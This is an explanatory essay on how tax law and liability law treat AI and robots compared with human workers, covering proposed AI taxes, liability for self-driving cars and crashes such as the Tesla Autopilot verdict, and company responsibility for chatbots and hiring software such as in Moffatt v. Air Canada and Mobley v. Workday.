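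In a 2017 interview, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates observed that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, and suggested a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work. Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* quotes from the interview. In an August 2026 essay, Gates proposed taxes on both robots and AI tokens. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as writing: "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

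Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said that the first proposal risked being "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University's business school argued that a robot tax would reduce investment and growth, as well as hiring at firms where robots help workers. Gates now answers that these critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that a richer economy can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". He wants to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper.

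In the 2026 essay, Gates also proposes reserving some jobs for people even after machines can do them. GeekWire explains that the idea is modeled on nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to. A robot could tell a patient about an incurable disease, but Gates thinks it should not. According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), some reservations would be permanent and others temporary, for people such as older factory workers who cannot realistically start a new career. In education and health care, Gates would protect the professions but let their members use AI.

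A permanent reservation of this kind does not necessarily conflict with Abbott's principle, which applies when a person and a machine do the same task. A patient may get something from a doctor's presence that no machine provides, in which case the tasks differ. But a customer gets the same money whoever approves a refund, so reserving that job for people would use $36,000 more in resources each year than the 40-cent program.

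For a clerk five years from retirement, the extra cost would be $180,000. The government could instead let the shop use the program and pay the clerk a full-wage pension. The clerk would be no poorer and would have more free time. The case for reserving the job therefore depends on Gates's claim that work is worth more to people than the pay.

Other people in business have backed similar taxes. OnLabor reports that executives at the investment firm Bridgewater want a tax on AI tokens and robots, and it compares the price of a token to a wage for machine labour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, the same as the bill's starting rate. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10 percent tax on its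 token use. That rate is higher than the employer's share of payroll tax but lower than the employer's and worker's shares combined.

### Other ways to tax AI

Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre, lists the options. Ten are taxes on data centres, and others fall on chips, data, AI companies or wealth in general. Only four tax automation itself, and employers would pay these: a robot tax, equal tax rates for labour and capital, a layoff tax, and a surcharge for displaced workers. Ramzanali does not recommend one approach in the paper, but endorsed Casar's bill when it came out.

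The table applies several designs to a shop that could replace a $40,000 clerk with either the program that costs 40 cents a question or one that costs $3.80. It leaves out corporate tax. The $3.80 program costs $2,000 a year less than the clerk's wage, so under a neutral tax system the shop would save about that much by switching to it.

| Rule | Yearly tax on the 40-cent program | Yearly tax on the $3.80 program | Shop's yearly saving from the $3.80 program |
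|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tax, as now | $0 | $0 | $5,060 |
| The bill's starting rate, 3% | $120 | $1,140 | $3,920 |
| AI tax at the payroll rate, 7.65% | $306 | $2,907 | $2,153 |
| No employer payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 layoff tax, spread over five years | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,060 |
| The same taxes the clerk's job brought in | $10,120 | $10,120 | –$5,060 |

The last row shows roughly the tax Gates proposed in 2017, which combines both halves of the payroll tax with income tax at 10 percent. The government would lose no revenue if the shop automated, but the tax would lead the shop to keep the clerk even though the program was cheaper. Replacing lost revenue and keeping the tax from influencing the employer's choice are separate goals that require very different taxes. The 40-cent program would be worth buying under every rule in the table.

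The layoff tax looks closer to neutral than the bill, but a shop that buys a program instead of hiring its next clerk would escape it, as would the new companies that Wamhoff and colleagues mention. If the shop hired the clerk and expected a one-in-four chance of later dismissing them, the tax would add $2,500 to the expected cost of hiring. A layoff tax therefore protects people who have jobs at the expense of people looking for one, and the payroll study suggests that young people looking for a first job may be the ones AI hurts most.

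Taxes on data centres are easier to collect, but they have little to do with jobs. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity that large data centres use. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity meters already exist, and the law would not have to define AI. But the tax would be the same whether the electricity was used to stream films or to run AI that answers refund questions.

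Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in those companies, so the public would gain if AI profits soared. Because the bill does not target the price of AI, it would not affect the shop's choice between clerk and program, as Korinek and Lockwood would want. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would tax technology companies to pay for help with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

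Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a special AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough money to fix the government's debts. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they complain that the debate has moved on to which tax to choose before settling what a tax should achieve. They would broadly reform the taxation of capital. Patel later surveyed the proposals with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

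Some economists would prefer higher taxes on corporate profits, but Casar replies that a company may have replaced many workers before its AI supplier makes any money. Ramzanali gives this some support, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. However, the shops and banks that save money by replacing workers may well be profitable, and a corporate tax would reach those savings.

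### Defining and collecting the tax

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that governments can define what they want to tax. Holtz-Eakin asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and raises the same question about tokens. A robot is hard to define because a robot arm, a dishwasher and a spreadsheet all do work that people once did.

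Tokens also have drawbacks as a tax base. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports the objection that providers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and that Mandarin takes two or three times as many as English. It also reports that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. If a million tokens cost $10, a fixed tax of 20 cents on them would be 2 percent of the price. After a 200-fold fall, they would cost five cents, and the tax would be four times the price.

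The bill avoids both problems by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. It still needs a way to value them when a company does not sell AI separately. If a help-desk package costs $100 a month, the seller has an incentive to claim that only $10 of the price is for AI, which would cut the tax from $3 to 30 cents. The token calculation limits this trick because tokens have a market price, but someone has to determine that price.

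Taxing value also weakens Casar's argument that revenue would grow along with unemployment. If the price of the 40-cent program fell to four cents, the tax on a clerk's yearly work would drop from $120 to $12, but the government would still lose the same payroll tax. Revenue would keep up with job losses only if companies' use of AI grew faster than its price fell.

Another objection, from Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, is that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes helps them. A shop that spends $4,000 on an AI assistant for its clerk would bear the same $120 tax as one that spends as much on AI to replace the clerk. Taxing only replacements would run into Katz's objection that a tax authority cannot tell them from helpful tools. A low rate on everything does limited harm, but the harm would grow if the rate had to reach 20 percent to fund the jobs programme.

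In May, Casar proposed taxing AI used by big corporations at a higher rate than AI used by individuals. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning this is backwards, because they would tax a family's AI tutor, which is a final service, but not a program that a shop uses in production.

Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute are concerned that data centres could move abroad. Moving a data centre would not by itself avoid Casar's tax, which falls on the company's AI business, not the building. The AI Daily Brief describes a more serious risk, that American companies would buy from foreign providers instead. *Position* argues that a tax at the point of sale captures value where customers use AI, so a foreign provider would owe it too.

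Collecting the tax from a provider with no American office would be hard, but the law could make the business customer pay it, as many countries do with value added tax on imported services. At $120 a year for a clerk's work, few shops would change provider to escape the tax. Casar answers concerns about competition with China by refusing to join "a race to the bottom".

Open-weight models are harder to tax. A shop that runs one on its own server buys no tokens, and under the bill it pays only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. If it dismisses ten clerks the week after installing the model, it clearly owes the tax. But if its business doubles and it uses the model to answer the extra questions instead of hiring, its wage bill has not fallen, and an inspector would have to estimate how many clerks it would have hired. A new shop that had never employed a clerk would be harder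 still to assess.

Congress could drop the workforce test and tax every company that runs a large open model. That would be simpler and closer to how paid services are taxed, but officials would have to find the servers and estimate how much work they do. As open models improve, a tax that is easy to collect from a few big providers gives companies more reason to run those models themselves.

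## Self-driving cars and the standard set for human drivers

Taxes make a machine cheaper to use than a worker. Accident law usually does the opposite, because companies have to pay for a larger share of the harm that software causes than of the harm that people cause. Driving is a good test case because people and software now do the same job on the same streets, and there are records of how often each crashes.

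### How courts judge a crash

When a person drives into someone, the victim normally has to prove negligence. Jurors ask what a reasonable driver would have done in the same circumstances. If a child runs into the road and a reasonable driver could not have stopped, the driver owes nothing, even for a terrible injury. If a careless driver was at work, the employer is also liable under the rule of vicarious liability, but it is less clear that this rule covers a firm's office software.

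When software is driving, a crash victim usually sues the manufacturer under product liability law. Most of the United States has had strict product liability since the 1960s, when California's supreme court held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even without negligence, and other states followed. The victim still has to show that a defect caused the injury.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) compares three crane accidents. In the first, an operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator is liable if careless. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use, and its maker is liable however carefully it built the crane. In the third, a computer-operated crane drops the frame in the wrong place. The law now treats the third accident like the second, but Abbott thinks it has more in common with the first, because the computer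 has taken over the operator's job and made the same mistake.

In practice, product liability for self-driving cars can resemble the negligence standard for human drivers. If a part leaves the factory cracked, the maker is liable for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. But if the driving software works as its engineers intended and the car still crashes, the victim has to show that the design was defective. Many states then ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

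Rules of proof can also favour the human driver, as two Florida appeals illustrate. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that one court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. In the other case, a motorcycle tipped over and its passenger was hurt. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer negligence unless the rider proved otherwise.

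### Abbott's two steps

Abbott wants to change the law in two steps. In the first, a maker that proves its driving system is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence. Jurors would ask whether a reasonable person would have avoided the crash, not how well the engineers designed the software. The maker would still pay any damages, because a computer owns nothing. The car's engine and brakes would stay under strict liability, since no person could do their work.

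The victim could challenge the maker's safety figures. If Tesla forecast one death every 200 million miles and the victim showed that the real rate was one every 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

Abbott defends this step with an example of two drivers, a person and a computer, who each cover ten billion miles. The person kills someone every 100 million miles and the computer, which is ten times safer, every billion miles, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer again would cut the total to 101, but replacing the person with a second, unimproved computer would cut it to 20. Abbott concludes that at some point the law should prioritize spreading safe machines over perfecting them.

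In the second step, courts would hold people to the machine's standard. Suppose a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran out 150 feet ahead. If the same car under computer control could have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human driver could have stopped in time. The standard would not apply where no suitable system existed, where the system cost too much, or where another rule required a human operator.

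Abbott sees this as an extension of an old rule. Since at least 1837, courts have held people of below-average ability to the standard of an ordinary person, because a clumsy driver's victims are hurt just as badly. Once computers drive better than people, all human drivers would fall below the standard. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for the accidents they cause.

Courts could instead ask whether it was reasonable to drive at all, but Abbott prefers to compare what the person and the computer would each have done in the crash itself. A computer may be ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice. A person who skids on black ice, where the computer would have skidded too, should not be liable merely for choosing to drive.

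### When the rule decides who drives

Suppose a taxi company can pay a driver $40,000 a year or rent driving software for the same price. The driver's accidents cause $5,000 of harm a year on average, of which a careful driver would have avoided $3,000. One program causes 10 percent less harm than the driver, and another causes 80 percent less. A careful driver would also have avoided 60 percent of the harm each program causes. Assume that strict liability means paying for all the harm, and that makers and insurers pass on whatever they pay.

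| Rule | Driver | Program 10% safer | Program 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for the driver, strict liability for software | $43,000 | $44,500 | $41,000 |
| Negligence for both, judged against a careful person (Abbott's first step) | $43,000 | $42,700 | $40,600 |
| Negligence for both, judged against the safest program (Abbott's second step) | $44,000 | $43,500 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability for both | $45,000 | $44,500 | $41,000 |

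Under the rules in the first row, the slightly safer program costs the company $1,500 more than the driver, although it would prevent $500 of harm a year. The much safer program costs $2,000 less than the driver, so the company would still choose it. The driver has an advantage because victims bear the $2,000 of harm that even a careful driver would have caused, while the maker pays for all the harm its software causes.

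Abbott's argument therefore matters most for programs that are only slightly safer than people, and these prevent the least harm. The program in the ten-billion-mile example is ten times safer, so every rule in the table would favour it. Small gains can still add up across millions of cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled the effect of selling self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver. In nearly all their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer.

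The first step would also do little if driving software, like the refund program, made odd mistakes that a careful person would avoid, such as braking for a shadow. If all the slightly safer program's accidents came from such mistakes, its maker would owe $4,500 under negligence, the same as under strict liability.

The table also leaves out payroll tax, which adds $3,060 to the cost of the driver. If the employer bears this tax, the slightly safer program is already $1,560 cheaper than the driver under the first rule. Accident law favours the driver by $2,000 and tax law favours the program by $3,060, so making only accident law neutral would increase the overall advantage of machines.

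### The case for keeping strict liability

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) call makers' worry about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to self-driving cars, and conclude from earlier vehicle lawsuits that the worry is justified. Defenders of strict liability reply that a company should have to weigh all the harm it causes. Suppose an upgrade costing $200 a car would prevent $400 of harm that no human driver could have avoided. A maker facing strict liability would install it, but under Abbott's first step the maker would owe nothing for those accidents and would have less reason to do so. Abbott accepts that the incentive would weaken, and suggests that regulators could set minimum safety standards.

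Strict liability also affects how much driving people do. In *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles*, Wagner cites a 1980 paper in which the economist Steven Shavell argued that negligence and strict liability both lead people to take care, but only strict liability also influences how much of a risky activity they engage in. For example, a careful taxi might still cause $2,000 of harm over perhaps 50,000 miles a year, or four cents a mile. Strict liability adds that amount to the fare, so some passengers take the train, whereas under negligence the fare excludes it because the taxi was driven carefully.

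The same reasoning applies to human drivers, whose careful driving also causes harm that nobody pays for, so it supports strict liability for both human and AI drivers. That rule is as neutral as Abbott's first step. In the table, it is the rule that makes the company pay the full cost of whichever driver it chooses. Abbott's second step comes close to the same rule, since it would make people almost strictly liable.

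A more practical worry for victims is having to study a program's code to prove that it was at fault. Abbott's test avoids this because jurors would look at what the car did. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also thinks that the ordinary fault rules can protect victims. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the accident, and Casey would "let the robot speak for itself". Jurors can learn what happened more easily from a car's cameras and sensors than from a human witness, provided the maker hands over the recordings.

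*Just Strict Liability* raises an objection that does not depend on costs. It argues that people owe one another human attention, and that anyone who hands this work to a machine has given up authentic care, even if the choice was reasonable. On this view, strict liability would make up for that failure. Like Craig's argument, this one treats a careful driver and a careful program as different. It is hard to accept for driving if the program injures far fewer people, because most pedestrians would rather be safe than have a stranger's attention.

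### Shavell's payment to the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) considers roads on which nearly every car drives itself. Rules about drivers' carelessness would then be useless, because nobody would be driving. Shavell finds that replacing those rules with strict liability for carmakers would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all.

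For example, suppose a better sensor in one of two identical cars would prevent collisions that cost the people in each car an average of $100 a year, saving $200 in all. The sensor costs $150. With no liability, buyers count only their own $100 and don't buy it. If each maker has to compensate the people in the other car, the sensor saves its maker $100 in payments, which lowers the price of the car. But buyers no longer lose anything in a crash, because the other maker compensates them. The sensor is still worth only $100 to buyer and maker together, so buyers still go without it.

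Shavell proposes that damages go to the state instead of the victim. Each maker would then still save $100 in payments, buyers would again count their own $100, and the sensor would be worth its price. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance. Ordinary strict liability does make cars safer for pedestrians, because pedestrians pay no one when a car hits them. Shavell's result also depends on self-driving cars having largely replaced human drivers, which is far from true today.

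Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a new system of manufacturer responsibility that would leave out the courts. It compares this system to workers' compensation, under which injured employees receive set payments without proving fault.

### Robotaxi crashes

The taxi example assumed one program was 80 percent safer than a person, and the largest set of real figures is close to that. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

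| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. These figures count every such crash, regardless of fault. The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, which fell by 48 percent and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

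Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review. The biggest uncertainty is in the comparison with human drivers. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human figures leave out freeways, the cities covered get hardly any snow, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. Its cars have also driven too few miles to compare deaths alone, since human drivers in the US cause roughly one death per 100 million miles.

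The main gap in the evidence on jobs is that the human crash figures cover all drivers, including drunk drivers and teenagers. Waymo says there are no public data on the crash rates of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the people its cars replace. Abbott's proposal has the same problem. It sometimes compares the machine with a reasonable person and sometimes with the average person, who is easier to beat because the average includes careless drivers.

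The public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people and traced such demands partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Waymo's injury crash rate is between five and six times lower than the human rate, so it would meet the tolerable level but not the hundredfold reduction.

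### Britain, the European Union and the American states

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in its section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the vehicles must also make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. British law already uses almost the same words for people, defining careless driving as driving that falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

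The Act therefore applies one standard to both, but the checks differ. A learner takes a short test, while a self-driving car needs government approval. A company, not the people in the car, will be responsible for how the car drives while it drives itself. The standard is hard to measure because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. The UK government consulted on draft principles in June 2026, and its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* puts the remaining regulations in the second half of 2027.

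British law makes it easier for victims of self-driving cars to get compensation than for victims of human drivers. Under a 2018 law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof of fault and can then claim the money back from the maker. The victim of a human driver has to prove negligence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It keeps strict liability for defective products and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To help with the problem of examining code, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. Makers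 remain responsible for defects that arise later from updates they control.

The directive covers claims against makers, while national law governs claims against drivers and owners. Germany comes closest to strict liability for both human and automated driving, because the keeper of a car generally pays for the injuries it causes in either case. However, German law sets a higher ceiling on damages for automated driving.

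The United States has no national liability rule for self-driving cars, so state law applies. Florida treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while it is switched on, which settles who has to obey traffic rules but leaves most compensation questions open. Michigan holds manufacturers that run certain self-driving fleets liable when the driving system is "at fault", which is close to Abbott's first step. In most states, a jury would still decide whether the software was defective.

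### The Tesla verdict

The best-known American verdict concerned a car that needed a human driver. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

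In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation, its share of about $129 million in losses, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

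Tesla argued that the car had no defect and that McGee alone was to blame, because carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups told the appeals court that the verdict would create a duty to install non-standard safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

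The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They mainly argue that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court based the limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in committee in March.

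The verdict does not settle how courts will treat a car with no driver. Abbott says that when a person and a machine share control, both the person and the maker can be liable, and the jury found both liable. But the size of the award supports Marchant and Bazzi's view that makers have reason to fear juries. Four-fifths of it is punitive, which no calculation of expected harm would predict. Tesla has since settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, so no jury will decide that case.

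### What the rules mean for drivers' jobs

According to Abbott, truck, bus and taxi drivers make up about 3 percent of the working population. Robotaxis have replaced few of them so far. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over four million miles a week, about as much as 4,000 full-time drivers would cover at 1,000 miles a week each.

Existing liability rules protect drivers' jobs only from software that is little better than they are. In the taxi example, the choice among the four rules affects whether the company replaces the driver with the slightly safer program only if the program costs between $38,500 and $40,500 a year, a range of just $2,000, or 5 percent of the driver's pay. If the program cost less, the company would replace the driver under every rule, and if it cost more, under none. Because the price of software tends to fall, liability rules mostly affect when companies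 replace drivers.

Abbott's first step would bring that date forward for slightly safer programs. Replacing the driver with one of these would prevent only $500 of harm a year, which would make it so-so automation. The second step, strict liability for both, would raise the cost of employing the driver by $1,000 or $2,000 a year. Self-employed drivers would pay it through their insurance premiums, and Abbott expects high premiums to push many people out of driving.

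Britain's approval test could affect drivers more abruptly, because companies cannot replace them with an unapproved system but nothing in the safety principles would slow replacement after approval. The wait until at least late 2027 gives British drivers some warning. The EU's rules probably raise costs most for makers of weak systems, so they should do little to keep good systems from replacing drivers. The Tesla verdict concerns a system that still needs a driver. If juries keep blaming makers for crashes involving inattentive drivers, makers may have more reason to build systems that need no driver.

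Abbott accepts that self-driving vehicles could increase unemployment and inequality, but doubts that accident law is the best tool for dealing with either. In the taxi example, using liability rules to keep a driver in place of the much safer program would cause $4,000 more harm each year to the people the taxi hit. Taxpayers could instead give the driver $4,000 a year towards retraining, which would cost the same amount and avoid the extra harm.

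## When a company answers for its software as it would for its staff

Accident law often makes driving software more expensive for a company to use than a human driver. In an office, the law may make software cheaper to use than staff. An employer usually has to pay when its clerk carelessly gives a customer wrong advice, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a program gives the same advice, the customer may have to prove that the company was careless, which is harder.

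### How vicarious liability works

Suppose a clerk wrongly tells a customer, without checking, that the shop will refund a $50 item, and the customer loses the money. To make the shop pay, the customer has to show that the clerk committed a wrong, was the shop's employee, and was acting within the scope of the job. H2O's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces this rule from an influential summary of American law. According to H2O, the scope of the job covers work that the employer assigned or controlled, but not something the employee did independently with no intent to serve the employer.

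The customer does not have to show that the shop did anything wrong, so the shop can be liable even if it trained the clerk well and checked the answers every week. The usual justification is that a business that profits from other people's work should also bear the harm that comes with it. The shop is separately liable if it was careless in choosing, training or supervising its staff.

Now suppose a program gives the wrong answer. A program is not a person and cannot commit a wrong, so the shop has nothing to be vicariously liable for. The customer has to show that the shop itself was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the program. If the shop thoroughly tested a reputable program, the customer may get nothing. Strict liability for defective products rarely helps, because it generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money lost through bad advice. Mihailis Diamantis, a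 law professor at the University of Iowa, points out in *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (2020) that algorithms are not people and many of the most important ones are not products, so the harm they cause does not fit neatly under either set of rules.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasons that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must divide responsibility among people and companies. The taskforce still thinks English law can generally handle such harm without special rules. A victim who has no contract often has to prove negligence, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May.

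A shop that replaces its clerk with a program could also keep the same responsibility if courts treat the program's answers as the shop's own. American agency law supports this treatment because it regards a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* goes further and proposes recognising autonomous systems as legal persons, if only in the way the law recognises organisations.

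### The airline and its chatbot

A Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows how little a court may need to blame the company. After losing a grandmother in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though it linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

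Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small claims tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for what its human staff said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

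Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the tribunal made two mistakes adding up its own figures.

Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which required a lack of care by the airline itself, rather than as vicarious liability. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A company with records of careful testing might have won. If a phone agent had carelessly given the same advice, the airline would have been liable even with good training records. The decision does not bind other courts.

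Some American states have since ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Neither law makes a company answer for a program as it would for an employee. In California, for example, a company can still argue that it took proper care.

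### Hiring software as an employer's agent

The company that sells the software may also have to answer in a discrimination case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead.

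Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only sold software. Lin held that a company becomes an employer's agent when it takes over something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software. These laws would cover a firm of human recruiters, and exempting a company that sells software to do the same work would, in Lin's words, "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

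Lin tested Workday's argument on an imaginary program that rejects everyone who went to a historically black college. Only the vendor knows this. The employers intend no discrimination, so unless the vendor counts as their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin did not treat every vendor as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision, and the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent.

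The agent in this reasoning is Workday the company, not its software, so the ruling leaves open whether an employer is vicariously liable for a program. It does apply the same rule to recruiters and software vendors, and employers remain liable as well. The ruling came early in the case and assumed Mobley's allegations were true, and Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose.

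In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*, 2025). The group could have been very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, according to the law firm Proskauer. Just over 15,000 people have joined. Lin later refused to dismiss the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

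The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of applicants nationwide. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined that group. It also says their statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most job applications end that way everywhere. The more relevant comparison is whether older applicants did worse where the feature was on, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

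### Discrimination that nobody intended

The dismissed claim points to another way a single rule can favour software. A manager who rejects older applicants on purpose is breaking the law, but a program has no purposes, so a victim usually has to rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

The newsletter Halle Privacy reports that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that rule for lending by ending disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change covers loan officers and lending models alike, but it protects a bank more when the bank uses a model, because a loan officer may leave evidence of prejudice and a model leaves none. States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with a student lender whose model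 used the default rate at the applicant's school, which led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants.

### Diamantis's employed algorithms

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes treating some algorithms as a company's employees when they cause harm. An algorithm would qualify if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's civil wrongs and crimes just as if a human employee had committed them. Diamantis says some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability. That is plausible but hard to check, since a company has little reason to admit it.

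A program the shop built itself would clearly meet both tests. A rented one is harder to classify because the shop benefits from it, decides what it may refund and can switch it off, but the vendor trains and updates the model. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) doubts that an employer has enough control over an autonomous and unpredictable system for vicarious liability to fit. But a shop does not control everything a clerk says either, and courts ask only whether it had the right to.

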